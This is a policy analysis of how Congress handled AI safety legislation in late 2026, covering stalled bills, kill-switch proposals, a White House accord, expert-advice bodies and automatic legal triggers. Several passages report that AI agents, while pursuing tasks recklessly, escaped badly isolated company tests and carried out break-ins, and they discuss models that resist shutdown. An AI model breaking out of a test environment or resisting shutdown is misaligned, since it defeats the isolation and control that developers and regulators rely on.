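Three senators led the main talks: Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Republican Majority Leader John Thune. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

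The House had four working days left before a six-week recess that would run past the election. Its Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would give China the lead. In the Senate, the second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, saw no solution close to a vote. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its September 15 policy lunch, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

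That day Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. They argued that the break-ins had removed any doubt about the damage AI agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley had also opened an investigation into OpenAI and sent it sixteen questions about the Hugging Face attack.

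By the next morning, the window for acting before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said in the article that a wider AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably after it too. He therefore asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a narrow bill requiring a "kill switch", a means of shutting an AI system down. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill at once, without a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). A conservative commentary, *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), defended the objection, arguing that Congress first needed to understand AI regulation better.

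On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to a bill creating an AI Safety Board, and Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and ignored conflicting state laws. He also said Congress should not legislate hastily or behind closed doors, though his own bill still had no public text.

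| Proposal | Main requirements | Older than the alarm? | Outcome in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Developers take reasonable care to prevent harm; federal power to block unsafe models; override of state AI laws | Partly; it built on a bill from the previous Congress | No agreement |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control | Yes | No vote before the recess |
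| Obernolte and Trahan (House) | Large developers publish safety frameworks; three-year override of state laws on AI development | Yes | No vote before the recess |
| Lieu and Moran (House) | A kill switch in powerful models; Homeland Security can order shutdowns | Yes | No vote before the recess |
| Kennedy | A kill switch that companies control | No | Paul objected |
| Warner | A board sets binding standards; access to models 45 days before release; incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours for imminent national security threats | No | Cruz objected |

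Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, also planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on September 15 that senators expected none of the Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley proposals to advance.

The two failed requests show that the bills lacked unanimous support, as almost any disputed bill would, but not how many senators would have voted for either one. Warner said nobody he had spoken to in either party thought Congress could do nothing. But agreement that Congress must act is a weak form of political will. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers divided over what to do even within their own parties.

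### How the bills fitted the break-ins

The known break-ins happened while companies were testing models, so a check just before public release could come too late. Warner's bill relied partly on such a check, but its security standards could also have covered how developers isolate their tests, and its reporting duties could have made them tell the government when isolation fails. The bill was probably the closest match to the dangers Congress had seen, although the board would still have had to write the standards.

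Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme addressed the other cause of the break-ins, models that pursue a task recklessly. Hawley thought the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and wanted to make sure it continued. The federal testers would have needed to isolate their own tests well, since the break-ins began in badly isolated tests.

The kill switch was a poorer fit because developers ran these tests and could presumably have stopped them once they knew what was happening. The harder task was noticing in time. A switch would matter more for a model that resisted shutdown, which is closer to Coxon's fear than to what happened in the summer. Kennedy's version would have left the switch with the companies and added little to their existing control. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's proposal would at least have let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown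 against a developer's wishes.

The House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have required developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. This would have helped outsiders judge a company's precautions, but the bill set no minimum standard for those precautions. Some safety advocates opposed the bill because it might also have displaced stricter state rules for three years.

The Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft is the hardest to judge. Negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. Such a duty could cover testing as well as release. Stan (2026) adds in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would have let the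 government block dangerous models. That power would have given officials a proper legal basis for what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June with an export control letter.

Four of the six proposals were older bills or grew out of one, so a shortage of prepared proposals doesn't explain the outcome.

### How good does a first law have to be?

On September 9, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules for the few companies with the most capable models, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. Lehane wrote that no first step would be perfect and that waiting too long to take one was the greater risk.

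A week later, a coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for stronger measures in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They wanted standards that the government writes and enforces, compulsory audits by independent bodies, and freedom for states to go further. They also warned Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

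OpenAI and the coalition agreed that voluntary promises were not enough but differed over how much to give up for a quick law. OpenAI's approach makes sense if Congress can strengthen a modest law later, and by November supporters of a second RAISE Act were trying to do the same with New York's law. The approach is riskier if the federal law also overrides state laws. A weak federal law adds some protection if it leaves California's and New York's rules in place, but replacing them could leave the country with less protection than before. Lehane preferred national rules but supported state laws until Congress acted, and wrote that making the rules uniform should not prevent them from changing.

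OpenAI's appeal warrants some caution. The company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and a federal law it had helped shape might suit it better than stricter rules elsewhere. Trump found it suspicious that an industry's leaders would ask for regulation that could ruin them. But Lehane endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had declined to support some of them before the recent jump in capabilities.

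On the day the statement appeared, Governor Newsom announced that he had signed two of the four bills. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. The legislature had passed both before the alarm, so they are evidence of the value of a state's steady work more than of its speed in a crisis.

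Coffee's theory of industry resistance explains this episode poorly. Several leading companies asked for rules, but the president and the Speaker resisted. The companies might well have fought over the details of a bill that had a real chance of passing, as they did in California, but no bill had that chance in September.

### The White House accord

Johnson and Trump called AI executives to the White House instead. On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the new official name for AI, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that they accepted:

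- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the others' reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The first layer includes making sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. As written, this addressed the summer's break-ins more directly than most of the bills did. The promise of outside auditors also revived a requirement from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed exactly two years earlier.

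But the accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but set no date or condition. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were taking responsibility. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing enormous share sales would put safety ahead of profit.

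The White House later added deadlines. On December 3, it said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired the auditors who would presumably apply them. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they don't create a penalty for breaking it.

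### The election and the next Congress

In September, many Democrats spoke of AI as work for 2027, and by early October the industry was bracing for a Democratic Congress, according to Gold (2026), *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*. Democrats won both chambers by wide margins in November and take control in January.

*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, while industry-funded groups did poorly. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become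 much more likely.

Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and so the obvious candidate to replace Cruz as its chair. She had already published principles on October 7 for an AI law with a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The same day, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. Cantwell opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, so the dispute over state laws will probably continue on terms more favourable to the states. In November Amodei published a more detailed plan for a law, including a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

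Any law will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which would require Republican votes. Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The accord he signed two weeks later mentions possible legislation, so he has left room to change his mind.

### Missed window or sensible delay?

Congress missed the chance to pass a law before the election. ABC News compared the moment with 2008 and the pandemic, when Congress and the White House moved quickly. In both of those crises, and after September 11, the president wanted a law. In September 2026 the president and the Speaker opposed one, which mattered a great deal because members had only days to act. The harm was also less visible than a market crash or a full hospital. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said, and most Republican leaders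 did not yet see this as one.

The delay arguably did little damage. Senators had not finished writing their bill by September 10, so the House would have had at most a few days to scrutinize it, much as with the surveillance bill of October 2001. The main Senate draft and the leading House bill would both have overridden state laws, so a rushed compromise could have weakened existing rules. A wait of a few months is also short compared with the years an agency can take to write regulations after a law passes.

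That defence would be stronger if Congress had done something modest in the meantime. A duty to report break-ins, with an expiry date and no effect on state law, would have cost companies little and given the next Congress better information. Warner called his bill as pared down as possible, but it still created a new regulator, and Kennedy's narrower bill left out reporting.

In Kingdon's terms, a window opened in the problem stream and closed within days, and the election then opened another in the politics stream. The second should last longer, because a new majority holds power for two years, whereas the first depended on short-lived fear. How well members use that time depends partly on how much they learn about the technology. The anonymous Democrat who had dismissed Coxon's warning favoured a proposed select committee on AI, because it would be "a waste" to have their own staff study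 the subject at length.

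## Technical expertise in legislatures during a fast crisis

In 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned that Congress rarely passes laws without a massive crisis. She said that something would eventually go wrong with AI, and that Congress might then legislate in a "knee-jerk" way. She wanted Congress to pass a few light rules early so that later crises would do less harm.

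Another answer is to give legislators expert staff before a crisis. In the worked example, preparation helped mainly by making crude laws rarer, and staff who understand a technology might catch a bad clause before it passes. Congress had an office of such experts until 1995, and in October 2026 a bipartisan group of House members introduced a bill to revive it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

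In the 1960s, congressional committees that oversaw federal research depended on witnesses from the agencies that would spend the money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get its own advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes the OTA's task as giving early indications of a technology's likely benefits and harms. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the office. A study could begin only at the request of a committee chair or the board, or on the director's initiative after consulting the board.

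OTA received $21.3 million in its last full year, about $33 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 from 1985 onward, and contractors supplied much of the specialist knowledge. For each assessment, the staff defined the question, gathered experts and interested groups who disagreed, and put the draft through peer review. The report set out options with their advantages and drawbacks but did not recommend one. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

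A full report could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that many reports came out well after Congress had made its decision. Such a study, if begun after the September 11 attacks, would have been finished more than a year after the PATRIOT Act passed. The window of September 2026 closed in eight days.

But OTA's staff also testified, wrote short memoranda and briefed members informally. Someone who has spent a year on a subject can answer a question about it in an afternoon, so work on the long reports could have prepared staff for a crisis, but only if the office had already studied roughly the right danger. The British influenza bill of 2020 suggests that preparing for a similar danger can still save weeks, though the preparation may leave out the most important legal power.

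### Why it closed

The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 had promised to shrink its staff. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, praised the agency's professionals but said that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, could do the same work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee making a similar argument about CRS. Congress cut off OTA's money but never repealed the law that created it.

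Some Republicans also thought the office was biased. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, found OTA's quality controls as careful as those of similar agencies, but accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit President Reagan's missile defence plan. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on the subject, and OTA refused. Rush Holt, a Democrat who later served in the House, said the office had simply reported that the technology would not work as claimed.

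The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) offers a different explanation, that too few members ever used the office. It argues that expert advice influences decisions only if it is credible, politically legitimate and relevant to what legislators are deciding, and that improving one of these usually weakens the others. OTA took most of a decade to become credible and legitimate, and it did not manage to be relevant. By 1977 the first director had resigned, and board members had placed their own aides in the office. The board later stopped taking part in hiring and choosing expert panels.

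This history is a reason not to wait for a warning before creating an expert office. A new office would have no reputation with either party during the weeks when members most needed to trust it. Any such office would also need to be useful in quiet years, or Congress might close it before the crisis it was meant for.

### The offices that took over

GAO began producing its own technology assessments in 2002 and had published 16 by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team of 49 people. The team has since grown to more than 100 full-time staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO’s Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program*. Dodaro (2025), then head of GAO, told senators that the team had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in a year.

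Such consultations and GAO's two-page summaries of technical subjects suit a crisis better than a long report. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), by GAO's acting head, lists 44 technology assessments finished or under way since 2019. Eight are about AI, including its use in medicine, cybersecurity and forecasting natural hazards. Three cover generative AI, but no title mentions loss of control or testing advanced models for dangerous abilities.

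GAO is also shrinking. Under its 2027 budget request, its workforce would be 10.2% smaller than at the end of fiscal year 2024. A House proposal in 2025 would have cut at least 2,200 people, or 63% of the staff, according to MeriTalk. Congress instead kept GAO's appropriation flat from 2025 to 2026, but GAO still lost staff because costs rose.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) specialises in quick answers to members' questions. It had 543 employees in 2019, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*, but they cover every subject Congress legislates on. The UK Parliament has a small Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989 and best known for four-page briefings. In 2020 it built a database of experts willing to advise Parliament on COVID-19, which let it find specialists without employing them all.

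American congressional staff have asked for something similar. In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that studies how government works, conducted interviews and reviewed existing resources to examine Congress's scientific advice. The American Institute of Physics reported that interviewees wanted more personal consultation with experts and a standing roster of specialists, because congressional offices relied on their own contact lists.

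NAPA also found that Congress had fewer people available to use the advice it received. Committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and hearings fell by 63% between the 1979–80 and 2015–16 Congresses. Meanwhile, more messages from constituents took up the time of members' personal staff. These figures measure capacity rather than the quality of laws, and they can't show how many mistakes more staff would have prevented.

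The National Academy of Public Administration recommended expanding the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small office to help committees recruit scientific advisers. It did not evaluate reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, since Congress had chosen for two decades to build up GAO instead. Fellowships can fill some of the gap in the meantime. TechCongress, for example, places technologists directly in congressional offices, where they can read a draft the night it arrives. But fellows are temporary, and each mainly helps a single office.

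### What experts would do in the first weeks

The first step after an alarm is to establish what happened. During the dispute over Fable 5, four House members could only send the Commerce Department written questions. An expert working for Congress could have asked for the Amazon report and repeated the tests on other models, as Anthropic did. The executive branch had the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major cyberattacks, but gabsherm counts it among the advisory bodies that have gone dormant or been dissolved in the middle of an investigation.

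Congress must then translate the danger into legal definitions. One draft that AI companies' lobbyists circulated in 2026 would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) calls this provision startling. A high threshold might be a reasonable way to prevent another improvised recall, but nobody has reported damage on that scale from the summer's break-ins. An adviser could tell members before a vote that the power might not cover similar break-ins.

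Checking a draft bill for mistakes takes subject experts as well as lawyers. Swagel believed that the 2008 rescue law's limit on what banks could charge for bad assets discouraged investors, and a finance specialist might have seen that problem within an hour. OTA would have been less useful here, because it studied technologies and did not draft laws. Lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel write bills for House members.

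The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could bring rival experts together and report where they disagreed. This method was best suited to judging advice from companies with a stake in the outcome. It was slow because it was thorough, but a standing panel that already knew the subject could do a smaller version in days.

Evidence can change what officials do. In a study in Brazil published in 2021, the economists Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini invited randomly chosen mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Sending the letters became 10 percentage points more common in those mayors' municipalities than in the others. But reminder letters are cheap, and hardly anyone campaigns against them. On guns, where the parties disagree deeply, American state legislators barely changed how they voted even after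 a mass shooting in their own district.

### Who advises Congress on AI

The Senate's largest effort to learn about AI was a series of nine closed forums between September and December 2023. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organised them with one other Democrat and two Republicans, and the guests included company heads, researchers, labour leaders and civil rights groups. The four senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024 but left committees to write the bills. The forums gave senators access to people with very different views, but did not create a permanent staff that could assess the next incident or check the next draft bill.

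Companies have kept their advisers. Moran (2026) reports in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 357 people. That is two and a half times OTA's staff limit. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists. Lobbyists also work on taxes, trade and other matters, so neither figure measures how many work on AI safety at a given moment.

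A lobbyist can know the subject well and give correct information, but a member may struggle to tell which parts serve the client, particularly when companies also produce most of the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that claims about the safety of AI systems rest on companies' own tests or on outside assessors that the companies choose. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat and one of the four members who questioned the June recall, has said that Congress must know much more about AI before it can legislate meaningfully.

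### CAISI's expertise and its independence

The federal government has some AI testers of its own at CAISI, which Leicht and Phillips-Robins described in July 2026 as the government's deepest source of AI expertise. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so Congress has no direct control over its work. A similar dependence on the executive branch led Congress to create OTA.

CAISI has also lost staff and independence since then. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to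 a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Closer contact with the White House could speed up the executive's response to a dangerous model, but it makes the center less useful to legislators, who may need to judge whether the White House is overreacting or doing too little. Without published research, legislators and outside scientists also have less to check the center's conclusions against. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that any collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise.

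Congress could better protect the center by establishing it in law. In June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The history of Biden's executive order suggests that a statute would make the center harder to abolish, though a president could still influence it through appointments.

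### Can AI tools make up for missing staff?

AI systems can now read a long bill in seconds, compare it with existing law and look for loopholes. That could be especially valuable on a morning like October 12, 2001, when House members had almost no time to read a new surveillance bill. Senate offices are allowed to use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety, McDaniel (2026) reported in September in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) cite critics who doubt that politicians can grasp how fast AI is changing if they never use it.

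AI has already made drafting faster, with mixed results. In August, AI-generated bills full of errors swamped the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, according to *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026). Drafts had become easy to write, so the burden moved to the lawyers who had to check them. In a crisis, a flood of such drafts could slow down the lawyers Congress needs most.

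Some of those errors may reflect careless use of weak tools, and trained staff with better models could get very different results. GAO expects AI to shorten parts of its audits, and Brown says other congressional offices might be able to use some of the tools GAO is developing. Using AI tools to work on AI bills creates a conflict of interest, because the companies that make the best tools would also have to obey the law. Offices could reduce the risk from this conflict by comparing models from several developers and having a person check the important points.

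### A revived office or a commission

Interest in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) grew after the alarm of September 2026. In *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, Tudor (2026) suggested reviving it for the age of AI. On October 29, four House Democrats and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to do so. According to *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Beyer, 2026), the new Congressional Office of Technology would give members unbiased feedback on legislation as well as reports on emerging technology.

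The bill would require answers to questions within two weeks because OTA was slow. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities or companies could serve for up to a year (Will 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). Two weeks would have been fast enough to help with the PATRIOT Act, but too slow for the eight days in September. The one-year limit would bring in people with recent knowledge of AI, but they would leave just as members were learning to trust them. Engineers on loan from AI companies would also need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

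The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget in 2019 dollars, and inflation since then makes that share even smaller. Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, and R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* notes that some conservatives still doubt OTA's effectiveness and worry about its political baggage.

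A temporary commission would be easier to start. Zoë Baird, who advised the commerce secretary in the Biden administration, proposed one on October 23 in Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. Its members would include congressional committee leaders, former officials, independent experts, public interest groups and AI developers. They would have six months to produce a first report on four subjects:

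- the government's role, including the capabilities it needs and what it could do in an emergency
- the duties of those who build or deploy AI, and how to enforce them
- how developers, agencies and allied countries should share information about risks
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China

Baird wanted the report by spring, when the new Congress could use it, but that would have required Congress to create the commission almost at once. If the new Congress creates it in January, the first report will arrive in July at the earliest. Her main precedent was also slow. The Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened a task force on intelligence sharing in April 2002 and had a detailed plan within six months. The official 9/11 Commission incorporated the task force's recommendations over the following 20 months, long after the PATRIOT Act had passed.

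Baird wants Congress to immediately require independent reviewers inside AI companies and a government safety review, while the commission designs the fuller law. The commission would resemble the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose plan for incident reporting was ready before Congress wanted it. But a commission disbands, so it may not be there to explain its plan when a crisis comes or to check legislators' changes.

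### Disputes that knowledge will not settle

Baird argues that once an industry warns that its own products could be catastrophic, the debate about whether government must act should be over. But members could believe every technical claim in those warnings and still disagree. Even with a better estimate of what AI agents can do, Cruz, for instance, would still have to decide how to divide power between Washington and the states. Obernolte supports both the new technology office and a temporary override of state laws on AI development, but many people who also want more expertise oppose the override.

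Experts also make value judgements when they decide what to study. Richard Sclove criticised OTA on this point in a report for the Wilson Center, arguing that the agency sometimes helped create the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective. Experts who count only deaths and financial losses in an AI assessment, for instance, have already chosen to leave out privacy and the concentration of power. Experts can also be wrong about their own subject, as Romano's example of the Basel II bank rules shows.

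These objections apply more to the idea that an expert office would produce agreement than to the idea that it could help prevent outcomes neither side wants, such as the flat $600 unemployment payment of 2020. Someone who knew the states' computer systems well could have warned both parties about them years earlier, but only Congress and the states could have paid for new ones.

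## Automatic triggers in law and their record

Expert staff can help legislators write a better law during a crisis, but the legislators still have to pass it. An automatic trigger removes that step because the legislature has already voted, while conditions were calm. This could avoid another stalemate like the one in September 2026. Congress has passed laws with triggers for more than two centuries, with mixed results.

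### The parts of a trigger

A trigger needs an indicator, which is the quantity being measured, and a threshold, which is the value at which the law responds. When a certifying body declares that the indicator has crossed the threshold, the law prescribes an action, such as paying a benefit or banning an import. The law may also let someone override the trigger by stopping the action or ordering it early. Even without such a clause, the legislature can override the trigger by passing another law. In Congress, this requires a vote of both chambers and either the president's signature or two-thirds majorities, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber cannot cancel an official's decision.

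| Trigger | Indicator and threshold | Certifying body | Action | How decision makers got around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended unemployment benefits, 1970 | A state's insured unemployment rate is at least 5%, and at least 120% of its recent level | State and federal labour departments | 13 or 20 more weeks of benefits | Separate emergency laws |
| Deficit law, 1985 | The forecast deficit exceeds a yearly target by more than $10 billion | Comptroller general, later the White House budget office | Spending cuts across most programmes | Easier targets, then a new system |
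| Deficit law, 2011 | Congress fails to agree on $1.2 trillion in savings by a set date | White House budget office | Spending cuts over about a decade | A delay, then higher spending limits |
| Pandemic bonds, 2017 | Cases, deaths, spread, growth and time elapsed | A private modelling firm | Grants to poor countries | A separate cash fund |

Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, argues that the use of automatic triggers has grown partly because they save politicians work, but also because politicians want to reduce conflict, bind their successors and avoid blame. A legislator who would never vote to cut a popular programme may vote for a formula that cuts it. According to Weaver, these motives also influence which trigger politicians choose, so the indicator may suit a political bargain better than it tracks the problem. Weaver warns that triggers often make policy harmfully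 rigid and lead people to fight over the statistics.

### Unemployment benefits

Congress created the Extended Benefits programme in 1970 for workers who have used up their regular unemployment benefits. The federal government and the states traditionally split the cost equally. According to *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (2021), the programme normally starts in a state when the insured unemployment rate is at least 5% and at least 120% of its average for the same 13 weeks in the previous two years. States may adopt alternative triggers.

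The Hawaii Department of Labor defines this rate as the share of covered workers who are eligible claimants in the regular programme, so it leaves out people who have moved on to extended benefits. Suppose a state has 100,000 covered workers and 6,000 regular claimants, a rate of 6%. If 1,500 claimants use up their regular benefits and no new claimants replace them, the rate falls to 4.5%. The extended programme then shuts down just as those 1,500 people, all still unemployed, need it.

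Extended unemployment benefits also turned off early in 33 states during the pandemic. California Policy Lab's *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* (2021) concludes that COVID-19 made the flaw worse, but that the flaw could end benefits too soon in any severe downturn, because long-term unemployment typically rises after the first wave of layoffs. The 120% test has a different flaw. If a state's rate stays at 8% for three years, by the third year it is only 100% of its recent average, so the state fails the test. In December 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two.

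Congress has repeatedly added schemes separate from the permanent programme. The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists four that followed it: the Magnuson Act, Federal Supplemental Benefits, Federal Supplemental Compensation and Emergency Unemployment Compensation. Another emergency programme ran from July 2008 to December 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014), also from the service, lists eleven laws that amended this later programme. In 2020 Congress added more weeks of benefits along with the flat $600 supplement.

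The trigger could still provide a minimum level of help before Congress agreed on anything more. But help beyond that minimum depended on political will, and the programme that began in 2008 needed repeated votes. Members may also prefer to pass emergency laws, because the reverse of Weaver's argument about blame is that voters are more likely to thank a politician for an emergency law than for a formula from 1970.

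### Deficit triggers that were meant never to fire

In December 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit law, named after its Senate sponsors. It set yearly deficit targets that fell from $171.9 billion in fiscal year 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was more than $10 billion over the target, spending would be cut automatically, half from defence and half from other programmes. Congress exempted some large programmes, including Social Security pensions. The sponsors made the cuts unattractive to both parties so that members would agree on better cuts first.

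The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, took effect on March 1, 1986. That July the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office, could not order them. Congress can remove the comptroller general, and the court held that an officer who answers to Congress cannot carry out the laws. Congress voted to keep the 1986 cuts. A 1987 law gave the certifying role to the White House budget office and moved the date for a zero deficit to 1993.

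The cuts depended on the forecast deficit rather than the actual one, so an optimistic forecast could prevent them. This is the fight over statistics that Weaver described. For fiscal year 1990, the target was $100 billion and the actual deficit was about $221 billion. Presidents ordered cuts in 1987 and 1989, but Congress then replaced them wholly or mostly with budget agreements. By the autumn of 1990, meeting the next target would have required cuts of about $85 billion. Congress instead limited spending and required new tax cuts or benefits to be paid for.

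The Budget Control Act of August 2011 set a trigger that lawmakers could not hide with a favorable forecast. A committee of twelve members of Congress was to propose savings, and if Congress had not enacted at least $1.2 trillion of them by January 15, 2012, automatic cuts would begin a year later. The committee announced in November 2011 that it had failed. Congress delayed the cuts by two months, and President Barack Obama ordered the first $85 billion in cuts on March 1, 2013.

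The threat of automatic cuts had therefore failed to produce an agreement, but the cuts did take effect. Congress then softened them. In April 2013 unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights, and within a week both chambers had voted to let the Federal Aviation Administration move money to end the leave. People who relied on less visible services got no such quick relief. Budget deals in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019 raised the spending limits for every year from 2014 to 2021.

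These laws threatened a harmful action, so legislators had good reason to cancel it when the threat failed. A safety trigger should be easier to defend because its supporters want the action to happen. The groups it burdened would probably still request exemptions.

### Pandemic bonds, COVID-19 and Ebola

After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank set up a fund to get money to poor countries faster. In July 2017 it arranged up to $425 million of cover by selling bonds to investors and making similar contracts with insurers. Donor governments and the bank paid for the cover. If an epidemic met set criteria, the investors lost some or all of their money, which went to affected countries as grants. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the criteria for a coronavirus:

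- twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- there were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the bank
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths
- confirmed cases made up more than 20% of the total
- cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially

The waiting period and the growth test did most to delay the COVID-19 payment. The twelve-week waiting period began on December 31, 2019, when China reported the first cluster, and ended on March 24. The growth test was first met for the week beginning March 31. It also needed the following week's data, so the modelling firm AIR Worldwide could not report until April 16, eleven weeks after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The bank divided $195.84 million among 64 countries on April 27 and finished paying it out by September 30.

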